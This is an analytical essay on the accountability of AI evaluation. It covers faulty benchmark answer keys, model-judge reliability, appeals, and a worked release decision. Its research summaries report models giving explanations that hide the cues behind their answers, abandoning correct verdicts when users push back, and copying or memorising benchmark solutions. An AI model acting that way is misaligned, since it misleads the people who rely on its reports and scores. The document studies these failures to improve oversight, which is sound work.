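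Transparency lets outsiders see the items and the rule, but that isn't enough to get an error corrected. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects language models, had two people review each of its 150 items. Both approved 149, and one reviewer called the remaining item clearly flawed. The paper reports this, but the test was already frozen, so the researchers left the item in. Changing a test does make new scores hard to compare with old ones, but they could have released a numbered second version.

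A judge's explanation isn't enough to let a developer challenge a score. If a judge marks down an email for sounding cold, the developer knows why the mark is low but may have no way to show that the email is warm.

### What auditors found in the answer keys

Fixed metrics do well on these conditions when the test is public, which has let people find many mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the exam's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 percent of MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were flawed, including 33 with the wrong answer in the key. One question's listed answer for how to prevent Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa. In a logic question, (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C was marked correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C incorrect, although the two formulas mean the same thing.

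These errors affected the rankings. When Gema and colleagues dropped the flawed virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to a tie for first. Rescoring a multiple-choice exam takes seconds and applies the same corrections to every system. But some disputes had no clear answer. For a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, one reputable source supported the answer key and another contradicted it.

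Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, has a higher error rate, perhaps partly because of how its developers chose the questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, reports that they rejected questions that leading models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. This filter removes questions with correct answer keys much more often than those with wrong ones, because a model that gives the right answer won't match a wrong key. If 3 percent of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16 percent.

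Human reviewers then narrowed the set, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientists, estimated that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. Scale AI did its own check and estimated an error rate of 18 percent.

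In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689, in some cases because experts disagreed. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, whose models are tested on the exam, so they had an interest in the result. But they published their revisions, so anyone who suspects favouritism can check them.

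Unit tests have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the full set of 500. The tests often required details that the task never mentioned. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

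METR's maintainers, by contrast, found a valid fix among the rejected changes for only one of 27 bugs. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model kept failing, and those problems are more likely to have faulty tests.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. It then audited that test too, estimated that about 30 percent of its 731 tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

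### Who was wrong in physics

A system can lose a point because it made a mistake, because the question or answer key is faulty, or because the grading program fails to recognise that the answer matches the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists separate these causes in six tests, using answers from GPT-5.6-Sol.

| Test | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Model's mistake |
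|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The model made only 19 of the 308 errors. In one PHYBench problem, it gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key had √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows that they are equal, but the program compared how the formulas were written and gave no credit. Ansari and colleagues regraded the corrected tests with a model judge that only had to decide whether two answers were equivalent. A judge limited to this task is about as contestable as a fixed metric, since a challenger can settle the matter with algebra.

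The total overstates how many marks the model lost unfairly, because for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark the physicists also checked questions it had answered correctly. For the other four tests, they checked only questions it had failed on every attempt, so they couldn't find mistakes in its favour, such as a wrong answer key that matched the model's wrong answer. Challenges in general have this weakness, because the people with the most reason to look for errors are those who lost marks.

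CritPt was the hardest to check. The physicists couldn't get its official solutions, and Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reports only overall scores. It gave GPT-5.6-Sol 32.3 percent on 70 problems, or about 23 correct answers. The physicists worked out their own solutions to 56 of those problems and, before changing any of the questions, gave the model 82.6 percent, or about 46 correct answers. Differences in how the two groups ran the model may explain some of the gap, but nobody can find out which answers they disagree on without the official verdicts.

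A similar disagreement in October 2026 ended in a correction. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. When Chandra and colleagues looked more closely and consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

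It probably helped that the answers were numbers. Chandra and colleagues had considered using a model judge to compare formulas but decided that it would add "an extraneous source of error", so they specified values for the quantities in each problem to get a numerical answer. After the final runs, they found two questions for which they hadn't fully specified the conventions, and they accepted answers under each of the conventions that the systems had chosen.

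The people running the test, not Astra, started the review. They became suspicious, and they knew the experts who could correct the answer key. They might not have looked so closely if a weaker model had given the same answers. They could also have missed any problem on which Astra and the expert had made the same mistake.

When a test is this open to challenge, its published questions can end up in training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 programming tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible, in one case by using a memorized detail from a project's release notes. Evaluators can avoid much of this contamination by keeping the questions private until they have scored the systems, then publishing everything. Challengers can then check the scores, but the evaluators will need new questions for the next round.

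### The secret formula in Houston

A formula can also be impossible to challenge. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical model that estimated each teacher's effect on test scores by comparing pupils' actual scores with predicted ones. The district used low EVAAS scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts. SAS, the company that owned EVAAS, treated its equations and code as trade secrets.

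Teachers and their union sued, and the district conceded that a teacher couldn't independently verify a score. Scores were also hard to correct. Because the model compared teachers with one another, correcting one score meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, found that without the secret information the scores would remain "impervious to challenge", and let the teachers take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. He rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

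EVAAS was a fixed metric, since it would have given the same result whoever ran it, but teachers could not dispute its output, just as rejected applicants could not dispute Harvard's estimates of their character. The mechanical objectivity Porter describes protects outsiders only if they can work through the rules themselves. The court didn't have to decide whether any teacher's score was wrong, because the teachers' complaint was that they had no fair way to find out.

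### Whether a judge's reasons explain its verdict

Someone who disputes a model judge's score can often see the answer, the prompt and the rubric. Repeating the scoring is harder because it requires access to the same model, and even then the score may vary from run to run. The hardest step is finding an error that both sides recognise.

How hard it is to challenge a score depends on the task. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gives models unsolved problems in mathematics and physics, which have no answer key, and has four evaluators decide whether a proposed solution works. For ten problems, all four accepted the same solution. For another eight, at least one evaluator accepted a solution, but the four didn't all accept the same one. The researchers list these problems for further checking. A specialist could settle such a disagreement by finding a gap in the argument, but there is no similar way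 to settle a dispute over whether an email sounds cold.

A model judge's written reasons seem to give a challenger something to refute. Refuting the only ground for a court's decision normally overturns it, but the same holds for a model's verdict only if the stated reasons produced it.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by changing something that shouldn't matter and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions and looked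 at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases.

These models are old, and they were answering questions rather than judging other systems' answers. Chehbouni and colleagues found no studies that had tested whether judges' explanations were faithful, but other results suggest that judges also give unfaithful explanations. Suppose a judge says it prefers the first of two answers because it is "more thorough", then prefers the other when the evaluator swaps their order. Thoroughness can't have decided both verdicts. The smallest Qwen3 judge reversed itself in this way on nearly a third of pairs. Mistral Small 3.2 gave almost all the research proposals it judged the same score, even though it wrote specific criticisms of them.

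The order of the score and the reasons matters too. A language model writes its reply in sequence, so reasons written after the score can't have influenced it. If the prompt asks for the reasons first, they could influence the score, though they won't necessarily.

If a developer refutes a judge's reason, the judge may therefore give the same verdict for a different reason. The refutation is still useful if a person reviews it, since the reviewer can see the judge's mistake whatever caused the low score.

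### Why asking again is not an appeal

In an appeal, someone else considers a specific complaint about a decision. When a model judge is rerun, the same judge scores the answer again without considering any complaint. If the low score came from random variation, another run may raise it, but could just as easily lower a competitor's deserved high score. If the low score came from a wrong interpretation of the question, the judge will probably make the same mistake again.

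Repeated requests also reward persistence. Suppose a judge passes a bad answer 20 percent of the time, each run is independent, and the developer needs only one pass. The chance of getting it in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

With five attempts, this is 67 percent. A company that can afford more attempts will do better than a rival whose answers are just as bad. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and averaging them, but then companies have no way to appeal a score.

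Objecting to the verdict can be worse than asking again, because models often change their answers when challenged. Laban and colleagues (2023) had ten models classify texts and then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?", which gave the models no new information. The models changed their answers 46 percent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by an average of 17 percent.

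Whether objections help depends on which verdicts the judge changes. Let r be the share of its verdicts that are right, v the share of right verdicts that it abandons when someone objects, and u the share of wrong verdicts that it corrects. If someone objects to every verdict, the new share of right verdicts is

r(1 − v) + (1 − r)u

With r = 0.85, v = 0.2 and u = 0.6, accuracy after the objections is 0.68 + 0.09, or 77 percent, down from 85 percent. The judge is three times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one, but its accuracy falls because far more of its verdicts were right to begin with. To stay at 85 percent, it would have to be 5.7 times as likely (0.85/0.15).

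Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator* that models were more likely to accept a counterargument when a user raised it in reply than when they had to choose between the two arguments side by side. Detailed reasoning made a counterargument more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong. Casual disagreement also swayed the models more than formal criticism did.

This suggests a better procedure for appeals. The evaluator can show the answer, the original verdict and the specific complaint to a different judge, or preferably a person, all at once and without saying which side is objecting. If the complaint succeeds, the evaluator should look for the same mistake in every other system's scores. Otherwise, only the companies that complained would benefit.

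### When courts use language models

Courts have long experience with disputed judgments, and some American judges have begun to consult language models. In a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping, Judge Kevin Newsom asked several models what the word ordinarily means. Supporters argue that models draw on huge amounts of everyday language, cost little and may be more consistent than people.

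In *Generative Misinterpretation*, an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that two gaps stand in the way of judges using language models to interpret legal texts. The first is a reliability gap. When they reran examples from the work of people who support the practice, small changes to the model, its settings or the question often changed the result enough to alter the outcome of a case. They compare this to a consumer survey with one respondent and an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot.

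The second is an epistemic gap, meaning the method may not measure what it is supposed to. A careful survey of breakfast-cereal buyers could reliably establish how hot they think the sun is without showing its actual temperature. Similarly, a model that always gives the same definition of "landscaping" may not reflect how English speakers use the word.

Other studies support both objections. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that changing the format of a question could completely change a model's interpretation, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Scher (2026), in *Beyond Words*, asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the legal text in eight federal appeals cases was ambiguous. It disagreed with the court in four, as would be expected from random guessing, although the sample is very small and the model is old.

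The two gaps correspond closely to reliability and validity in AI evaluation, but scoring differs from legal interpretation because a score can be useful just for what it does. Grimmelman and colleagues accept that models are good at tasks where people value text in this way, such as writing code. If a developer uses a judge to choose between two drafts of a product and customers prefer the chosen one, it hardly matters whether the judge's stated reasons actually led to its choice.

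A court ruling has no such test, because no later event will show whether a trampoline counts as landscaping. According to Grimmelman and colleagues, people accept rulings largely because judges reason their way from the legal sources to a conclusion. A model can write a convincing opinion without reasoning this way, so a convincing opinion is no longer good evidence that anyone did.

Court judges generally may not discuss a case with outsiders without telling the parties, and Scher argues that consulting a chatbot may break this rule. The parties can't answer an argument they never hear. Similarly, a company can't answer a model judge's criticism if it receives only the score.

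The comparison with courts matters little when a team uses scores to improve its own product, but a great deal when a score decides who wins a contract or, as Dussert proposes, which systems may stay in use. The losing side then has to accept a decision that may never be tested in any other way, so it has good reason to ask for a hearing.

### Rules, standards and rubrics

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow described the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A driver knows in advance that 60 breaks the speed limit, but learns only afterwards, from a court, whether 60 was excessive on a wet road at night.

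Exact match, BLEU and unit tests are rules, because their criteria are fixed before they are applied. A rule can be bad, like the test that required the name "get_annotation", but anyone who reads that test can see what is wrong with it. EVAAS's criteria were also fixed in advance, but the teachers couldn't read them, so they got little of the protection that rules usually offer. A holistic verdict applies a standard, since a judge told to "rate the quality of this email" decides most of what "quality" means while reading the email.

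Legal standards become more definite over time because courts publish their reasons and follow earlier decisions. Drivers gradually learn what counts as excessive speed, for example. A model judge's verdict on one email has no effect on its verdict on the next, unless someone adds the first verdict to the prompt. Evaluators could build something like case law by publishing disputed verdicts and writing the outcomes into the rubric, but they would then have to regrade old answers.

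Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules make the most sense for situations that come up often. Model judges change this calculation because they can apply a standard thousands of times for very little money. But disputing a verdict still takes a person's time, so the number of verdicts can grow much faster than anyone's ability to check them.

A rubric falls between a rule and a standard, and its scores are easiest to challenge when the evaluator publishes the judge's verdict on each item. Suppose a rubric for the email declining a wedding invitation gives 3 points for a clear refusal, 3 for the right date, 2 for thanking the hosts and 2 for warmth. A judge fails the email on the date and on warmth, for a total of 5. If the developer shows that the date matches the invitation, the score rises to 8. The developer can't prove that the email is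 warm, but both sides know that only 2 points remain in dispute. If the judge had given only an overall 5 out of 10, nobody could tell how much the date had affected the score.

*PRL-Bench* (2026), a test based on physics research, instructs its judge to produce this kind of record. The judge must mark each part of a problem right or wrong, choose one type of error, such as a calculation error or a missing answer, and give a reason in one to three sentences. A physicist who disagrees with a mark can go straight to the step in question.

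*Fyan* (2026) describes a judge that checks whether a mathematical statement keeps its meaning when translated into a formal language that a computer can verify. The judge records and grades the differences it finds. On 300 statements, it seemed to raise 39 false alarms, but only 10 remained after a recheck of all the human labels, so most of the apparent mistakes were in the labels. The judge also missed 46 real changes of meaning. In each case, it had recorded the differences but classed them as permitted conversions, so a mathematician can see which classifications to dispute.

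## How much accountability a model judge can keep

A successful challenge corrects a score, but someone may still have to answer for the mistake. Suppose a company releases a health chatbot because a model judge rated its advice safe, and the advice then harms patients. Correcting the score won't help the patients much. They will want to know who decided to rely on that judge and what consequences the people who made that decision will face.

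Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The consequences include fines, bad publicity and a veto over the actor's decision. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Audit offices, for example, usually report waste and leave parliament to act.

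Openness isn't enough for accountability under this definition. A company that publishes its scores and prompts gives outsiders useful information, but nobody in particular has to examine it, and the company doesn't have to answer questions.

### Who answers for a score

Neither a fixed metric nor a model judge can be held accountable, because neither can be penalized. A model judge is more easily mistaken for an accountable official because it will produce a justification for any verdict on request, but it has no obligation to do so and there is no penalty if the justification is bad. Retiring a bad judge protects later users, but the people who chose it may never have to explain their choice.

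The people responsible for a model judge's verdict can be hard to single out. One company trains the judge, another hosts it, a consultant writes the rubric, a product team sets the pass mark and an executive approves the release. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, any of its members, or each person in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers the last of these, individual responsibility, the fairest, and disciplinary tribunals apply it to doctors. It works badly for model judges because nobody can tell how much of a wrong verdict came from the wording of the prompt and how much from the judge's training. The most practical rule is probably to hold whoever relies on a score responsible for all of it, and let them take the matter up with their suppliers.

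### Whether judges remove accountability

Fixed metrics helped hold evaluators accountable in four ways. They limited evaluators' discretion, because a program that counts correct answers gives nobody a chance to favour anyone. They committed evaluators to a scoring rule before the results came in. They let outsiders repeat the calculation. And when a score was wrong, someone could find the fault by checking the question, the answer key and the program separately.

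A critic could argue from this that model judges destroy accountability:

1. A forum can hold evaluators to account only if it can check their work.
2. Fixed metrics made this possible by limiting discretion, committing evaluators in advance, allowing repetition and locating faults.
3. A holistic verdict from a model does none of these things.
4. A forum therefore can't hold evaluators to account if they rely on such verdicts.

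In practice, people often couldn't check the results of fixed metrics. Houston's teachers couldn't reproduce the ratings a formula gave them, and for years many published BLEU scores were hard to reproduce too. Work can also be checked when there is no formula. A tribunal of surgeons can ask a surgeon accused of negligence about each decision, even if the surgeon followed no formula. An evaluator who used a model judge can tell a forum why they chose that judge, but not why it passed a particular answer, so they have to show evidence that the judge is accurate on similar answers instead.

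A holistic verdict does none of the four things when an evaluator picks and prompts the judge in private, but evaluators can restore some of what is missing.

Evaluators who hand the marking to a model lose discretion over single answers but gain it over the set-up, including the wording of the judge's prompt. Zhang (2026) measured the effect of that wording in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*. Zhang put 400 harmful requests from a public test called HarmBench to six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked every response as harmful or not under twelve different prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses marked harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent depending on the prompt.

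Most of this variation came from superficial wording. Prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" generally produced higher rates than prompts that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The effect was small for some models, such as GPT-4.1, whose rate stayed between 3.2 and 5.2 percent. It was largest for copyright requests, where people can reasonably disagree about what counts as harm. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt's judgments were right.

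An evaluator can restore the advance commitment by depositing the exact prompt, judge version and pass mark with someone else before testing. Choosing the prompt still takes judgment, but the evaluator has to do it before seeing any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a thorough version where evaluators get approval for their experiments and draft their reports before they start working on the model.

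Outsiders can repeat the scoring if the judge is a model that anyone can download and keep. But a second run will also repeat the judge's mistakes, so a forum also needs people to label some of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the names of the systems. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an essay on evaluation practice, warns against reviewers approving the model's work without checking it, which is easier to do when they can already see its verdict.

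The forum also has to know how to read the result of such a check. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and compared their plain agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, κ was 33 to 41 points lower than A.

The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are safe. If 5 of 100 are dangerous, a judge that passes everything still has 95 percent agreement, but its κ is 0 because C is also 95 percent. A judge that catches four of the five dangerous answers and wrongly flags four safe ones also has 95 percent agreement, but its κ is about 0.59. An evaluator who told a forum only that the judge was "95 percent accurate" would have left out whether it catches dangerous answers.

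Fault is the hardest thing to establish from the records. Saved transcripts can show that a parser misread a verdict, or that the judge noted a dangerous dose but still passed the answer. They can't show whether a better prompt would have prevented the mistake, although rerunning the judge with a different prompt can test this. This is another reason to decide in advance who is responsible for a wrong score.

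Having an outside body run the scoring limits discretion further. NIST, the American measurement laboratory that scored DARPA's speech contests, started such a programme in July 2026. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a sealed environment in which NIST tests volunteers' models on unseen data and scores them all the same way. The first tasks involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. Because participation is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

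### When developers grade themselves

Accountability is hardest to keep when a developer tests its own model with its own judge. The developer knows which result it wants and can adjust the judge's prompt until it gets that result.

Zhang's data show how much a developer could gain by choosing its judge's prompt, because Sonnet was both a judge and one of the six models tested. When Sonnet judged its own responses under twelve different prompts, its harmful rate ranged from 4.8 to 21.9 percent. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model with a rate above 10 percent. Sonnet would pass under three of the prompts and fail under nine. If the developer tried three prompts at random and reported only the lowest rate, the model would have a 62 percent chance of passing. Nobody could tell from the published figure that the developer had tried the other two.

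There are good reasons to let developers test their own models. They know the systems best and can test them before anyone else has access. Companies also ran their own tests when the scores came from fixed metrics. But if a company released its model's answers to a multiple-choice exam, anyone with the answer key could grade them again. If only the company has access to the judge model, outsiders can at best use a different one, and the company can dismiss a worse result as a quirk of that judge.

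Releasing the transcripts would let others at least look for mistakes, but some are too dangerous to publish, such as detailed answers about making weapons. Accountability is still possible without publication, because a body other than the public can do the checking. A government institute could read the transcripts in confidence, have experts label a sample and run its own judge. The public would then have to trust the institute, which would have to answer to a minister or a parliament.

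Depositing the judge's prompt in advance would stop a developer from choosing it after seeing the results, but the developer could still have spent the previous six months training the model to get high scores from the judge.

### Once scores have consequences

Developers will target any score that decides who wins a contract or what a company may release. With fixed metrics, they can train on material that resembles the test, or handle little beyond the cases in the unit tests. With a judge, they can do much the same and can also build the judge into the system being evaluated.

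Dietz studies this in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, which covers information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Researchers first compare a judge's assessments of existing systems with people's and find that they agree well. Developers then use the same kind of judge to improve their products, by having it reorder search results, filter training data or choose between drafts, and people do prefer the improved versions. But these systems now reflect the judge's standard for a good answer, including its mistakes, so the earlier check no longer applies. Dietz calls this the co-adaptation spiral.

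A real improvement can still produce a misleading ranking. Suppose a judge passes 95 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones, and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. System A submits its first draft, which is good half the time. System B writes equally good drafts but has a copy of the judge. It submits the first draft that the judge passes, or the fourth if the judge rejects the first three. System C writes better drafts and doesn't use the judge.

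| System | Answers that are really good | Answers the judge passes |
|---|---|---|
| A: first draft | 50% | 58% |
| B: up to four drafts, chosen by the judge | 80% | 97% |
| C: better drafts, no judge inside | 85% | 84% |

Using the judge made B much better than A, but it also raised B's score far above that of C, the best of the three. A customer who bought the system with the highest score would get a worse product than C.

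A system can't use a fixed metric this way if the answer key is secret. B, for example, couldn't use exact match to choose between its drafts. A judge that needs no key can run inside any system. Dietz therefore recommends basing evaluations on material that a language model couldn't guess from the question, such as experts' lists of the facts a good answer must contain. People decide what matters, and the model only checks whether the answer contains each fact. Evaluators can also publish the judge without making it easy to optimize against, by keeping the lists secret until they have scored every system.

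Dietz also wants the judge to be independent of the systems it scores and evaluators to check it against new human labels in every round. Using a panel of judges or varying the prompt won't be enough. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a shorter account of the same work, points out that developers can build anything they know about the evaluation into the system. They can train against a panel just as they can against a single judge, but human judgment stays outside the system.

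This last claim is a little too strong. Developers can train a model to predict what people will like, and a system can learn to exploit human weaknesses such as a liking for flattery. But a developer can't repeatedly test a system on next month's reviewers in advance, so optimising for their verdicts is slower and less exact. Dietz's paper is a short argument with no new experiments. It cites studies in which model judges became unreliable when they scored systems built on model judges, but it doesn't estimate how many leaderboards already have the problem.

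### What current guidance makes checkable

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al., 2026) provides 45 questions for evaluators to answer about a judge, arranged on five cards. Many cover routine details, like the judge's version and the full prompt. The most useful ones for a forum cover what evaluators usually leave out: which models and prompts they tried, how each one performed, whether they changed the criteria after seeing the results, and why they stopped adjusting. An evaluator filling in the cards after trying all twelve of Zhang's prompts would have to list them. The cards also call for a description of the harm that could result from using the scores to make decisions. But nobody has to fill in the cards, and a reader can't confirm that a list of rejected prompts is complete.

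Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should also save records of what both the judge and the system did, number each version of the evaluation, and tune prompts on different questions from those used for the final result. With those records, an auditor could find the answer behind any verdict and mark it again. Evaluators should also decide explicitly whether to automate the scoring at all, because automation can draw them towards qualities that a machine can easily score. The guidance builds on a draft from NIST. In its January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST hopes for "voluntary adoption".

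The European Union's rules come with a more powerful forum, the European Commission, which can demand information, get access to a model and even order a recall. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those powers began on 2 August 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Commission says is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, requires their evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both within the test and in the outside world. A developer that used a private judge and then deleted it would have trouble showing that its result was reproducible.

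The code also requires outside evaluators, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, describes two exemptions. Developers don't need outside evaluators if they can't find qualified ones, or if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. That comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, so a developer's own test results could help it avoid an outside check. This makes it especially important for the Commission to see how the developer got those results.

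### Judges in safety arguments

Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices often have to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a judge's scores can serve as evidence in a safety case. The paper uses an imaginary clinic in which one language model plays an anaesthetist and lists a patient's risks before surgery. Other models play specialists and make their own lists, and a judge compares the lists.

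Their example of a critical risk is bleomycin, a cancer drug. Even years after taking it, patients can suffer fatal lung damage if they get too much oxygen during an operation. The judge scores the anaesthetist's list out of 100, with up to 30 points for covering the specialist's risks, 30 for critical items, 20 for correctness, and 10 each for the order of the risks and the recommended actions. A list that leaves out a critical item can get at most 40 percent of the points for critical items.

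Suppose the anaesthetist's list is perfect except that it omits bleomycin, one of ten risks on the specialist's list. It gets 27 points for coverage, 12 for critical items and all 40 of the other points, for a total of 79. That counts as "medium" agreement, although the mistake could kill the patient. Clegg and colleagues therefore cap the score of any list that misses a major critical item at 69, which is "low", and require a person to review it. But if the specialist's list omits bleomycin too, the two lists match perfectly and nothing triggers a review.

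Clegg and colleagues also found that the judge's explanation of its scoring wasn't good evidence of how it had reached a score. The explanation included an exact formula for coverage, but the prompt behind the score didn't contain that formula, and nothing showed that the model had done the division. The prompt also included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies, but didn't specify by how much. Clegg and colleagues recommend passing calculations to an ordinary program that others can trace. That would fix the arithmetic, but a model would still decide which risks match, and it might not recognise an unusual abbreviation.

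Researchers have also tried using language models to review safety cases. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a model rates a case from 1 to 5, where 1 means it needs no changes. This could help reviewers find gaps. But if a safety case relies on one model's scores and another model approves it, it's possible that no person has examined the evidence, even though a person signed the form.

### Citation counts and model ratings

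Universities face a similar choice when they assess research. Citation counts are a fixed metric, since anyone who uses the same database on the same day gets the same total. But they are easy to inflate, because researchers can cite themselves and their friends. Reading the work is a better test but costs far more. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework of 2021, expert panels graded more than 185,000 pieces of research, and funding bodies use the results to help distribute about £2 billion a year. Some researchers now suggest that model ratings could replace citation counts or support the panels.

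In 2024 the information scientist Mike Thelwall had ChatGPT-4 grade 51 of his own articles by the framework's criteria. Single grades correlated with Thelwall's at 0.28 on average, and the average of 15 grades per article correlated at 0.51. In a follow-up study, the correlation reached 0.67 when the model saw only titles and abstracts. This accuracy is promising, but authors write their own abstracts and could rewrite them in an afternoon if money depended on the ratings, whereas citations take years to collect.

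The effect on accountability depends on what the model replaces. If it replaces a citation count, a department that disputes its rating can no longer check it by recounting the citations. If it replaces a panel, the department loses named experts whose colleagues know their work and can criticise them. But the panels weren't very open to challenge either, because the framework published only overall results for each department and deleted the grades of individual articles. A university that used a model could publish every article's grade, since no panel member would have to face an offended colleague.

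### A release decision, worked through

Suppose a company wants to release a new version of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines and can reorder prescriptions. A public institute, financially independent of the company, runs the evaluation. Before the evaluation starts, the company and the institute deposit the judge, the prompts, the pass marks and the method of calculation with a regulator. Pharmacists write 2,000 questions. For each one, they list the facts a safe answer must include and the errors that would make an answer dangerous. They publish these lists only after the scoring.

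*HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with people, divides its scoring between a program and model judges. The program checks records of each agent's actions for protected actions taken without permission. The model judges assess only what depends on language. Two people independently label a sample of the judges' cases, and a third settles their disagreements.

A program checks whether the chatbot ever reordered a prescription without the patient's confirmation, and a single case blocks the release. A frozen judge with downloadable weights then compares each answer with the pharmacists' lists and flags any that look dangerous, but people decide which ones are. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) supports this division of work, because the model judges it tested differed most from people on measures of safety. It recommends using model judges as a first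 pass.

Suppose the judge flags 60 of the 2,000 answers. Pharmacists read all 60, mixed with a random sample of 600 that the judge passed, without knowing which are which. They find 12 dangerous answers among those it flagged and 3 among those it passed. The estimated number of dangerous answers is

12 + 1,940 × 3/600 = 21.7

or about 1.1 percent of the 2,000. The 95 percent margin of error runs from roughly 0.7 to 2 percent. If the deposited rule requires the upper end to be below 1.5 percent, the chatbot fails. A company that counted only the confirmed flags would have reported 0.6 percent and released it.

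At three minutes an answer, two pharmacists would each need 33 hours to read all 660 answers. That is little time for a company about to give medical information to the public. The institute could save time by having them read only the answers on which several judges disagree. Dussert suggests using such disagreement to decide when to call in a person. But judges can make the same mistake, so the institute would still need the random sample.

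A second model gives each answer an overall mark for clarity and tone. The institute publishes the average of these marks, but the average can't block the release or make up for a dangerous answer. Nobody could fully explain such a mark to a forum, so it shouldn't decide anything that has to be explained.

| Part of the decision | How it is settled | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering without permission | A program checks the records | The institute, if it finds a fault in the program or the records |
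| Dangerous advice | A judge flags answers and two pharmacists decide | A third pharmacist, then an appeal panel |
| Clarity and tone | A model gives an overall mark | Nobody, since the mark has no effect |
| Release | An executive signs, if the chatbot has passed | The regulator, which can veto it |

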